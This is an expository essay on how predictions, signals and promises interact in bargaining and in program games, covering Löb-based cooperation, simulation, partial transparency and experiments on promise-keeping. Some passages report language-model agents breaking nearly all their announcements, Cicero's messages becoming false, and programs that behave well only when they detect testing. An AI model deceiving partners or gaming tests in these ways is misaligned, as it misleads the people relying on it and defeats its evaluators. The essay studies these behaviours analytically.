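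Random predictions can be right on average here. Suppose the program predicts exactly 70% for five patients in seven, of whom 90% die, and slightly more than 70% for the rest, of whom 20% die. Then 70% of all the patients die (5/7 × 90% + 2/7 × 20%). But a doctor who looked only at the predictions of exactly 70% would see a death rate of 90%. How well such predictions match outcomes therefore depends on how finely someone groups them when checking.

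### Agents that do the opposite of what others predict

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. One of its subjects, Bob, defies any prediction he is shown. He doesn't do something if the prediction gives it a probability of at least 50%, and he does it if the probability is lower. Researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do once he has seen its answer.

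Askell identifies three assumptions that can't all be true: that some process predicts every process accurately, that another process always departs from the prediction it receives, and that someone gives the first process's predictions to the second. She compares this to the halting problem in computer science, where a similar argument shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. She suggests accepting that nobody can always predict an agent like Bob, even with full information about him. This may not be very troubling, because the predictions fail where they affect what Bob does.

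The machine can still predict Bob accurately if it keeps the prediction from him, because he defeats only public predictions. Grunberg and Modigliani make this distinction between private and public predictions.

The argument is also compatible with two agents predicting each other, because it only rules out an accurate predictor whose predictions reach someone determined to falsify them. In the demand game, B usually has no reason to falsify A's prediction, because if B demanded 6 when A expected 5, B would get nothing. In the crate game, B does have a reason, because it gains by leaving goods out exactly when A expects a full crate. B can defend itself there by randomising, and A's best prediction is then a probability.

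Bob is also unusual in how abruptly he reacts. If he instead acted with a probability of 100% minus the forecast, a forecast of 50% would be correct. A crowd can be easier to forecast than one rebel because its total response can change gradually with the forecast. Suppose 1,000 drivers each avoid a road when they expect more traffic than they will tolerate, and their limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 cars. A forecast of 800 cars brings 200 drivers, but a forecast of 500 brings 500. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits." In his model, a group with enough hermits settles into a stable pattern as people correct their mistaken expectations, so a forecaster can make a correct public prediction without knowing how many will believe it.

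### Fitting the signal to the evidence, or the evidence to the signal

B can match its signal to A's prediction by announcing what A already expects, or by changing A's evidence so that A comes to expect what B wants to announce.

B can easily persuade A that it will do what A already expects. If A expects B to demand 5, B announces 5 and then demands it. B gets no more than it would by staying silent, unless A was unsure of its prediction.

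B can get more by changing the evidence A uses to predict its demand. Suppose another partner offers B $6 if the talks with A fail, and B shows A the signed letter. A can see that B would lose money by settling for less than $6, so A expects B to demand at least that much, and B can truthfully announce that it will demand $6. If B only claimed to have an offer, A would have to consider whether B would make the same claim without one.

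If the letter is forged but A believes it, A expects B to demand 6, so A demands 4. B's best choice is then to demand 6, as it announced. The predicted, signalled and actual demands all match, although A has been fooled about B's reasons. So p = m = a rules out a false signal about B's choice, but not false evidence about B's reasons for it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar distinction for predictive models between learning, which fits predictions to how people currently behave, and steering, which changes how they behave. A company can make its model more accurate by steering its customers towards behaviour that the model predicts well.

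A signal that matches a mistaken prediction can also be false. Suppose A believes that B always fills its crates, because the firm's previous owner did. B says, "The crate will be full," and A doesn't inspect it. B then leaves out $5 worth of goods. B's signal matches A's prediction (p = m), but B's action matches neither. B chooses the signal because A is mistaken, and uses it to keep A from finding out. The fourth step of the construction excludes this, because B may announce only what it will still want to do after A has responded.

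B also needs to know how A interprets announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, recorded the private plans, public announcements and actions of language models in six repeated games. In one, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive meal. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, and groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7%. The Llama agents usually said they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 points each on average. The GPT agents did the opposite and earned 2. In both groups, a listener could have predicted the orders quite well by reversing the announcements.

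When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An announcement that one listener will believe may therefore mislead another, even if the speaker behaves the same way.

### Cicero

Cicero, an artificial agent that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, was an early attempt to tie messages to both planned and predicted moves. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, chose its own best response, and wrote messages that fitted this plan. According to Meta, it also predicted what moves the others expected it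 to make. Filters blocked many messages that contradicted the plan. However, Cicero updated its plan whenever it sent or received a message and played the latest version, so a message could be true when it was sent and false by the end of the turn. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which people knew that some of the players were Cicero. Their software detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, but Cicero seems to have kept its word more often than people did. Even so, people marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Cicero's messages also had little to do with its success. When copies of Cicero played each other,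 even the most useful form of communication gained them only about 0.2 of a supply centre (one of the territories that decide the game), which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Announcing how often one will refuse

An agent can also announce how it will respond to whatever the other side does. In the ultimatum game, A offers B a share of $10 and keeps the rest if B accepts. If B refuses, both get nothing. A will offer $1 if it predicts that B will accept anything, and $5 if it predicts that B will refuse anything lower. But if A honestly considers $4.90 fair, it will offer that, B will refuse, and both will get nothing.

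Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a policy between these two. B accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer of x with a probability just under 5/(10 − x). A keeps 10 − x when B accepts, so A averages just under $5 from any offer below $5. The table gives the limits of these values.

| A offers | B accepts with probability | A gets on average | B gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
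| $4 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

B accepts most low offers, so two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness will usually reach a deal, but A can't gain by making a low offer. B refuses just often enough that A has no reason to persuade itself that a smaller offer is fair, and B's refusals don't have to be acts of revenge.

However, the policy fails the fourth step if B makes a new choice after seeing the offer. Once A has offered $4, B gets $4 by accepting and only $3.33 on average by following the policy. A will therefore expect B to follow the policy only if A has evidence that B chooses policies and sticks to them. The fair policy in Slepnev's game had the same requirement.

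If A wrongly predicts that B will accept anything, it offers $1. Both then get nothing 44% of the time, and B averages $0.56 instead of the $1 it would get by always accepting. Suppose a fraction s of proposers recognise B's policy and offer $5, while the rest offer $1. B averages 5s + 0.56(1 − s), which is more than $1 if s is above 10%. Always insisting on $5 would require s to be above 20%, as in Slepnev's game, so sometimes accepting $1 halves the share of proposers who must recognise B's policy.

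Even small errors in A's prediction can matter, because the policy leaves A almost indifferent. If A thinks B will accept $4 with a probability of 90% instead of 83%, A expects to make $5.40 from offering $4, so it makes that offer. B could guard against this by accepting only 70% of $4 offers. A would then have to overestimate that rate by more than 13 percentage points before offering $4 looked worthwhile. But B would average only $2.80 from the $4 offers it still received.

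The policy can also fail because of other responders. Suppose B accepts 70% of offers of $3, which gives A $4.90 on average, but some other responders always accept. If A can't tell the responders apart and more than about one in 21 always accepts, A earns more on average by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5.

If A overestimates how tough B is, the mistake does B no harm. For example, if A expects B to refuse everything below $5, A offers $5.

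When a refusal would be disastrous for both, B can give in much more often. In one version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the other gets −1. If neither swerves, both get −100. They could average 2 each by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver insists on going straight, B can swerve up to 97% of the time and still leave that driver with an average of less than 2. But if the other driver fails to foresee this and goes straight, B averages about −4, whereas it would get −1 by always swerving.

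Applying the policy to a machine that always offers $4 only wastes money, because refusing it one time in six can't change its offer. However, if B makes an exception for such machines, a proposer that can foresee this has a reason to build one. B can sensibly make an exception when the offer is a fact of nature, such as a field that yields a poor crop, because nobody chose the yield with B's policy in mind. An opponent's machine is harder to judge, since B may not know whether its designer expected to meet someone like B.

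### Barta's nested conditional

B can also make its choice depend on A's policy. Silas Barta suggested a signal of this kind in an online discussion of cooperation. B says it will cooperate if and only if A's cooperation depends on B's in the same way.

Let P mean "B cooperates" and Q mean "A cooperates." Treated as plain logic, B's signal is P ⇔ (Q ⇔ P), where ⇔ means "if and only if." This is equivalent to Q, so B would be asserting only that A will cooperate, and nothing about itself.

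Barta replied that the signal concerns expectations, which the formula leaves out. B will cooperate if and only if it expects A to follow this rule: cooperate if and only if A expects B to cooperate. B therefore has to predict how A's choice depends on A's expectations, not just whether A will cooperate.

The table compares this with the simpler signal "I will cooperate if and only if I expect you to." It assumes that each side correctly predicts the other's action and that B also knows A's policy.

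| A's policy | B uses the simple conditional | B uses Barta's conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | B cooperates | B refuses |
| Never cooperate | B refuses | B refuses |
| Cooperate if and only if it expects B to | Both cooperate or both refuse | Both cooperate |
| Cooperate if and only if it expects B to refuse | No consistent outcome | B refuses and A cooperates |

Barta's conditional does better than the simple conditional against an A that cooperates only when it expects cooperation in return. With the simple conditional, each side may refuse because it correctly expects the other to refuse. With Barta's, A's policy alone makes B cooperate, so joint refusal is no longer a fixed point.

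The conditional also has some awkward results. B refuses to cooperate with someone who always cooperates, which gives B a better outcome in a prisoner's dilemma but makes the conditional less appealing. And if two agents both use Barta's conditional and take it literally, they refuse each other, because each cooperates only with users of the simple conditional, which neither of them uses. To cooperate, they would need a test that also recognised their own rule.

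Barta aimed to show that some signals would encourage cooperation if people could make them much more reliable, but did not work out a full formal version. A record of past cooperation would not be enough to make them that reliable. Someone who always cooperates and someone who cooperates only when they expect it in return behave identically as long as they expect others to cooperate, so B could watch A for years without learning which policy A has.

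## What changes when each side can read or simulate the other's decision procedure?

If A's policy is a computer program, B can learn it by reading the program or running a copy, without watching A for years. A can't signal a demand of 5 and then demand 7, as it could in the bargaining described so far, because the program it shows B is the one that makes the demand. A's signal and B's prediction both come from the program's text, so if B works out correctly what the program will do, the predicted, signalled and actual actions match (p = m = a).

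Working that out can be hard, because A's program may choose its action by reading B's. Game theorists study the problem in program games, in which each player submits a program that can read or simulate the other's program before acting. In the version in *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), one computer runs both programs, so a player can't submit one program and run another.

Most of this work is about the prisoner's dilemma. In Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

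### Recognising a copy

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described similar programs in the 1980s.

This program avoids the regress of mutual modelling because it compares the other program's text with its own instead of predicting what that program will do. The players don't need a special theory of rational choice either, because submitting a different program causes the other program to act differently. Soares and Fallenstein's identical programs, by contrast, had to treat their two choices as linked.

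The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment to the code. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the original will now defect against the edited copy. Two groups of programmers who had the same idea but wrote it differently would each get 1 instead of 3.

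### Cooperating because of a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot, a program whose choice depends on what the other program does rather than how it is written. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since the proof is easy. As long as its logic proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

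When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that both do cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

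The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate." If C has a proof, both FairBots will find it and cooperate, so C is true if it is provable. According to Löb's theorem, a system of logic that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C. For the two FairBots, the argument goes like this:

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
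2. Suppose S is provable. Then it is also provable that S is provable, because the proof can be checked step by step. Together with S itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, the programs find it and cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate.
4. Step 3 has established exactly what S means, so S now has a proof.
5. Since S is provable, step 3 implies that both programs cooperate.

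Nothing here assumes that either program will cooperate. The argument uses only their rule and their ability to find proofs.

FairBot's rule resembles the simple signal "I will cooperate if and only if I expect you to," which left two fixed points, joint cooperation and joint refusal. Requiring FairBot to prove its expectation selects joint cooperation, because it cooperates if it finds a proof and defects only if it doesn't. A program with the opposite default cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. By the same argument, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier.

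When this lenient program meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects, which is the worst possible result for the lenient program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved this, settling a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's definition turns it into the other program, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot must be the one that defects.

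A real program can't search forever, so Critch and colleagues use a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length. They show that two of them still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Trying every possible text in order would take far too long, but a designer could have the program try the known proof first. The limit also gives other players a reason to write clear programs, because FairBot defects against a program that will cooperate if its code is too tangled for FairBot to prove this.

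FairBot cooperates even with programs that would cooperate with anyone, although defecting against them would earn 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against unconditional cooperators. Barta's conditional also refused to cooperate with them, but two agents who used it refused to cooperate with each other as well. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself, because a PrudentBot meets both conditions.

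Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could use the same reasoning. Suppose two companies each have a firm policy to cooperate once they know that the other will. After inspecting each other's rules and staff, they sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement isn't a contract and adds no penalties, but each company reads it, concludes that the other will cooperate, and cooperates. The statement is therefore both a prediction and a signal. This depends mostly on the inspections, because a company's written rules don't determine its conduct the way a program's text does. Critch and colleagues also only conjecture that a proof of this simple form exists.

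### Simulating the other program

B could also run A's program to find out what it does. But if A's program starts by running B's, each simulation starts another, so neither program finishes.

Oesterheld (2018) solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program responds to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another. If the probability is 5%, the chain passes through 20 programs on average before one cooperates outright. The program that simulated it copies this choice, and so on back to the start, so the two programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

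A program that always defects can exploit this outright cooperation, getting 4 instead of 1 in 5% of games. That raises its average to 1.15, still far below the 3 it could get by cooperating. Defecting would earn more than cooperating only if the probability of outright cooperation were above two thirds. A lower probability reduces the defector's gain but makes the chains longer, averaging about 100 programs at 1%.

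| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against the same idea in different code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Oesterheld's | Cooperates | Usually defects | Cooperates |

The 2022 note shows that the last three programs also cooperate with each other, if PrudentBot's second check allows for a program that occasionally cooperates with a defector. Two designers who chose different methods would therefore still get 3 each.

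Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that B can run a program as opaque as a large neural network, even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it. Simulation becomes harder with three players, because each program has two others to simulate. If each simulation has a 5% chance of stopping without starting others, it starts 1.9 more on average, so their number keeps growing. The paper avoids this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how deep the simulations go. Without shared random numbers, simulating programs can sustain only some of the outcomes that programs like Tennenholtz's can.

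### Plans that sometimes leak

People and companies can't hand over their decision procedures, but others may still learn their plans. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) calls players translucent if each believes that changing its own plan might lead the others to change theirs.

In one example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and news of the discussion might reach the other firm. Suppose suing gains a firm $1 million, being sued costs it $20 million, and there is a 10% chance of a leak. If each firm would respond to a leaked plan to sue by suing too, planning to sue gains $1 million but costs $2 million on average (10% of $20 million), so neither firm sues. In general, the firms cooperate if the probability of a leak times the cost of being sued is greater than the gain from suing, which here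 means a probability above 5%.

The firm that hears of the plan has good reason to sue, since suing always gains it $1 million and holding back would no longer keep the peace. In Schelling's terms, the prospect of retaliation is therefore a warning rather than a threat. Unlike players in a program game, the firms don't need to know each other's plans. Each only has to believe that the other might learn of its plan, so they still cooperate if both overestimate the chance of a leak.

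A leak is a signal the sender didn't choose to send, so it is harder to fake than an announcement. But it prevents conflict only when the other side's best response hurts the player whose plan leaked. In the demand game, the best response helps that player. If A learns that B plans to demand 7, A's best response is to demand 3, so a likely enough leak gives B a reason to plan the higher demand.

### Paying to simulate

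Reading or running someone's program may also cost money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a case in which Alice could let an artificial agent from a company called Bobble invest her $100,000. If the agent cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble could instead instruct it to take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and keeps her money in the bank, so neither gains anything.

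Bobble now shares enough of the code for Alice to simulate the agent at a cost of $7,000. The agent can't tell whether she has done so, or at least can't react to it. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust the agent blindly, and Bobble would then do better to steal. As with the inspected crate in the previous section, the two can settle on probabilities:

- Bobble instructs the agent to steal 7% of the time. Simulating then saves Alice an average of $7,000 (7% of $100,000), which is exactly what it costs.
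- Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts the agent blindly. Stealing succeeds one time in six and earns Bobble $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Making simulation cheaper doesn't make Alice use it more often, since she still has to keep Bobble indifferent. Instead, Bobble steals less often, and does so only 1% of the time if simulation costs $1,000. Alice never finds simulation worthwhile if it costs more than $20,000.

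In another equilibrium, Bobble usually steals, and Alice keeps her money in the bank without simulating Bobble. Being able to simulate therefore makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can benefit both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player.

In other games, simulation can help one player at the other's expense, or hurt both if they can cooperate only while the simulated player's choice stays private. In the demand game, simulating can hurt the player who does it. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulating player always makes its best response to what it finds. If A always simulates B and B knows this, B can demand 9 and leave A with 1, as in Slepnev's game.

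### Showing part of a program

An agent can have many kinds of partial knowledge of another's program, between reading all of it and seeing nothing. Duclaux and colleagues represent these with transparency maps. A transparency map converts the program B submitted into a belief for A's program to act on, which assigns a probability to each program B might have submitted. With full transparency, the belief gives 100% to B's actual program, and with none, it is the same whatever B submits.

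Suppose A learns only that B's program is one of four similar ones, each equally likely, and that A's program would cooperate with three of them. A then believes there is a 75% chance that B's program is one of those three. In the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a caution level, the lowest such chance at which it cooperates. A's program therefore cooperates if its caution level is 70% and defects if it is 80%.

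Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a set of eight programs, including the limited version of FairBot. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the map removes. With a caution level of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the map removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common, and from 48% upwards every population ended in full cooperation.

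Less cautious programs needed less information to cooperate. At a caution level of 50%, cooperation appeared once the map removed 14% of the uncertainty if it grouped programs by behaviour, or 7% if it grouped them by code similarity. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full transparency. The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs and maps. The single sharp threshold also assumes one answer to an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. Under the other answer, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but there is no single clear threshold at which it begins.

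Suppose B lets A read every line of its program except the one that sets its demand. B can change that line without A noticing, so nothing A does can depend on the change. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can always make such hidden changes, the possible outcomes are the same as if neither could see anything, at least when neither player chooses its program at random. A small disclosure can therefore be more useful than a large one. B could tell A all it needs to know by showing only the line that sets its demand, provided A could be sure that no other line overrode it.

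Testing has the same weakness as the missing line. If B's program can tell A's test cases from the real negotiation, B can make it behave well in the tests and differently afterwards.

### Revealing private facts on conditions

Reading a program reveals how a player will respond to the facts, but not necessarily what the facts are. B's program might demand more if B has another offer, and A could read that rule without learning whether B has one. B could prove that it has one, but the proof might reveal something else that A could use against B.

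*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses an example about war, which might look like this with numbers added. Two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country 2 would win 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. Fighting is therefore worth 60 to a strong country 2 and 20 to a weak one. Country 1 makes a single offer without knowing whether country 2 is strong or weak.

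If country 1 offers 60, country 2 accepts either way and country 1 keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when country 2 is weak but has to fight when country 2 is strong, and war is worth only 20 to country 1. The low offer is better on average unless country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is above two thirds. Country 1 may therefore fight a strong country 2 and waste 20, although both sides would have preferred some divisions to war.

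Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Without an inspection, country 1 has to guess which of two locations is weak, and its losses from a wrong guess would be too great. Country 2 may therefore prefer war to revealing the weak point.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's setup, each side's program reads the other's before choosing what to reveal. Country 2's program could admit the inspectors only if country 1's program will give a strong country 2 a share of 70 and leave the weak point alone. Country 1 then gets 30 instead of 20, and a strong country 2 gets 70 instead of 60. If country 1 submits any other program, it learns nothing. The information therefore goes only to a program that won't exploit it. In DiGiovanni's later post, by contrast, the bargainer had to avoid looking because the other side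 could punish it for what it learned.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support every outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it, including efficient outcomes. Players must be able to verify what the others reveal, so that a weak army can't pass for a strong one. The proof uses programs that recognise each other exactly, as Tennenholtz's do. DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's simulating program to private information. This version doesn't require identical code, but players may gain slightly by switching programs.

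### Which split, and whose program?

In the prisoner's dilemma, programs that can read each other make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, which it wasn't before. The demand game already had an equilibrium for every division of the $10, and the difficulty was choosing between them. Transparency doesn't remove any of them. If A submits "always demand 3" and B submits "always demand 7," neither can gain by submitting something else, however much the programs can read. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in which players don't randomize survives at every level of transparency. Kovařík and colleagues prove the same for simulation, whatever it costs.

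Programs also add some bad outcomes. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the other could force on it. In the demand game that minimum is zero, because A can leave B with nothing by demanding $10. Both players could therefore submit the same program, which demands $2 if the other program is identical and $10 otherwise. Each would get $2 and the remaining $6 would be wasted, but a player who switched to a greedier program would get nothing.

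The theory of translucent players doesn't narrow the choice either. It rules out a strategy only if its best possible outcome is worse than another strategy's worst. Every demand earns nothing if the other side demands 10, so the rule excludes none of them.

Some theorists get a unique answer by changing what a player assumes about its own alternatives. Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, assumes that if a player had chosen differently, the others would have predicted that different choice. At most one outcome then survives, and no other outcome is better for everyone. Fourny notes that program games keep the usual assumption that the other side's program stays fixed when a player considers changing its own. But the uniqueness result covers only games without ties, and the demand game has many, since every pair of demands above $10 pays both players nothing. When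 both players choose at once, there may also be no surviving outcome.

The choice between splits therefore falls to whoever chooses the programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, designers who had never met could write compatible programs because "cooperate" meant the same thing to all of them, but in the demand game each designer has to choose a number to demand. Suppose A's program demands 5 if it can prove that B's will demand 5 or less, and otherwise demands 10. B's program demands 6 if it can prove that A's will demand 4 or less, and otherwise demands 10. A's program never demands 4 or less, so B's demands 10, and A's does too. Both designers get nothing, even if their programs predict each other perfectly.

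A designer could write a more flexible program that gives way to a fixed demand. But like the programs that lower their demands after a conflict, it would give other designers a reason to submit a high fixed demand. Whether a high demand is worthwhile depends on how likely the other program is to be flexible. The designers have to estimate that chance before there is any program to read, so they must rely on what they know of each other's interests, past conduct and ideas of fairness.

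## What should trust in a bargaining partner rest on?

Most bargainers can't read or simulate each other's decision procedures, so they have to judge how far to rely on each other from what they see and hear. Suppose A and B can end their talks now with $5 each, or A can make a concession today in return for B's promise to make one tomorrow. If both concede, each gets $10. If only A concedes, B gets $14 and A gets nothing.

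A might go first because it predicts that B will concede. Perhaps B needs A's business next year, or a court would make B pay. A then needs no promise and relies on B much as a commuter relies on a train. If B doesn't concede, A's forecast was wrong, but that alone gives A no complaint. A might instead go first because B said it would concede and A took B's word. If B then keeps the $14, A has a complaint as well as a wrong forecast, because B has let it down.

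In predictive trust, A bases its prediction p on everything it knows about B, and treats B's announcement m as one piece of evidence among others. When A trusts B's word, A expects B to do what it announced because B announced it. A can have either kind of trust without the other. For example, A may be sure that a dishonest partner will pay because the partner is contractually bound to, and A may take the word of an old friend who has a poor record of keeping it.

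Philosophers disagree about where the complaint comes from, and *Breaking the right way* (Chennells and Michael, 2022) sets out two of the main views. Thomas Scanlon holds that someone who deliberately leads another person to expect an action and rely on it must carry it out unless that person agrees otherwise. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who commit themselves jointly can normally cancel the commitment only together. Chennells and Michael add that nobody would need such assurances if they could predict everyone perfectly. A promise is therefore most useful when A's other evidence leaves A unsure what its partner will do.

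### How far should a promise move a prediction?

The answer depends on how often people make the promise when they will concede and how often they make it when they won't. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) measured both rates in *Promises and Partnership*. They had students in California play a game with almost the same payoffs as above, in which B could first send A a written message. Of the 52 people in B's role who chose to concede, 38 (73%) had promised to, as had 10 (26%) of the 39 who chose not to.

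Suppose that, before hearing from B, A puts the chance that B will concede at 30%. Of 1,000 such partners, 300 will concede, and about 219 of them will promise to. About 180 of the 700 who won't concede will also promise to. About 219 of the 399 promises are therefore true, so A should put the chance at 55% after hearing one. Going first pays A $10 if B concedes and nothing otherwise, while ending the talks pays a sure $5, so A should go first if the chance is above 50%. B's promise contradicts A's prediction, and it should lead A to go first instead of ending the talks.

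| A's estimate before B speaks | After a promise | After a message without a promise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 4% |
| 30% | 55% | 13% |
| 60% | 81% | 35% |
| 90% | 96% | 77% |

With these rates, a promise changes what A should do only if A's initial estimate is between 26% and 73%. Below 26%, a promise raises the estimate, but A should still end the talks. Above 73%, A should go first even if B says nothing about conceding. If A starts at exactly 0%, no promise can change the estimate, as with Bagwell's follower who was certain of the leader's move.

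A promise is evidence only because conceders make it more often than others do, here by a factor of 2.85. If everyone promised, A would learn nothing. Dayan's lecture *Mindgames* (2023) gives an example. A shopper who walks a long way to the oranges shows the shopkeeper that they like oranges, and the shopkeeper can charge them more next time. A shrewd shopper standing beside the apples will therefore take an apple even if they somewhat prefer oranges. A shopkeeper who realises this learns nothing from the choice and leaves the price alone. Signals can still be informative when most of them are false, as in the Mod-Signal experiment.

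A must also avoid counting B's promise twice. Suppose A estimates a 30% chance that B will keep it because A saw B make the same promise in ten earlier negotiations and keep it in three. That estimate is already based on cases where B made the promise, so hearing it again should leave the estimate at 30%.

Listeners in the California experiment used promises fairly well. Charness and Dufwenberg ran one version in which A got $5 for staying out and another in which A got $7. In the $5 version, 92% of listeners went first after a promise and 50% did without one. In the $7 version, 67% went first after a promise and 28% did without one. Going first after a promise was worth $7.50 on average in the $5 version and $8.33 in the $7 version, given how often people in B's role conceded. Listeners therefore gained by believing promises in both versions.

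### Promising against the evidence

A partner, B, that has kept its promise to concede three times in ten may still make that promise sincerely. The philosopher Berislav Marušić examines the difficulty this raises in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), using promises such as being faithful for life. If B accepts what the evidence suggests, it thinks it will probably fail, so its promise to A seems insincere. But B seems irrational if it believes, against the evidence, that it will concede. People still make such promises all the time, and some of them matter a great deal.

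Marušić denies that B can avoid the problem by promising only to try. He argues that if conceding is up to B, B can decide whether to concede instead of predicting whether it will. The reasons that support a decision differ from those that support a prediction. B can therefore believe that it will concede because conceding is important enough to do, even though an onlooker with the same statistics would bet against it. Hieronymi distinguishes predicting from deciding on a similar basis, although she doesn't think the two need separate standpoints.

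Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who tells someone something assures them that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth. A listener who believes the speaker accepts that assurance, which is more than treating the words as evidence of the facts. If promises work the same way, B's promise gives A a reason to trust B that evidence about B can't replace.

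One objection is that B may have decided just as sincerely before its past failures. The record would then show both what B tends to decide and how little its decisions have achieved, and B can hardly ignore that when it decides again. B could respond by changing something, for instance by having a colleague sign the second concession in advance. But that would be new evidence, which A can assess for itself.

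Even if B may believe it will concede because it has decided to, A can't make that decision for B. If there is a 30% chance that B will concede, A expects $3 from going first and gets $5 from ending the talks, and having a justified complaint afterwards wouldn't make up the $2 difference.

Scanlon's account faces a further problem, because B's duty depends on A's expectation. If A expects B to concede only because B has a duty to, the duty and the expectation depend on each other, which resembles the regress in mutual modelling. If B's record leads A to expect nothing, it is unclear what duty the promise has created.

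Even if these objections hold, B's promise may oblige it to concede, whatever A's estimate of the chance that it will. A should still use that estimate to decide whether to go first, so it can accept that B is bound and decline to take the risk. B can then offer something besides its word, such as a deposit that A keeps if B doesn't concede. If B has a 30% chance of conceding, a deposit of about $2.90 would make going first worthwhile for A. With a deposit of more than $4, B would earn less by breaking its word than by keeping it, so A would no longer need to trust B.

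### Why do people keep their promises?

How much A can infer from past promises depends on why people kept them. In the California experiment, which each person played once, B chose whether to roll a die. If B didn't roll, B got $14 and A got nothing. If B rolled, B got $10 and A got $12 unless the die showed a one, so A got $10 on average. Because A could also get nothing when B rolled, an A who got nothing couldn't be sure that B had chosen not to roll.

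| Version | People in B's role who rolled | People in A's role who went in | Pairs in which both did |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for staying out, no messages | 44% | 56% | 20% |
| $5 for staying out, B could write to A | 67% | 74% | 50% |
| $7 for staying out, no messages | 25% | 23% | 8% |
| $7 for staying out, B could write to A | 49% | 47% | 31% |

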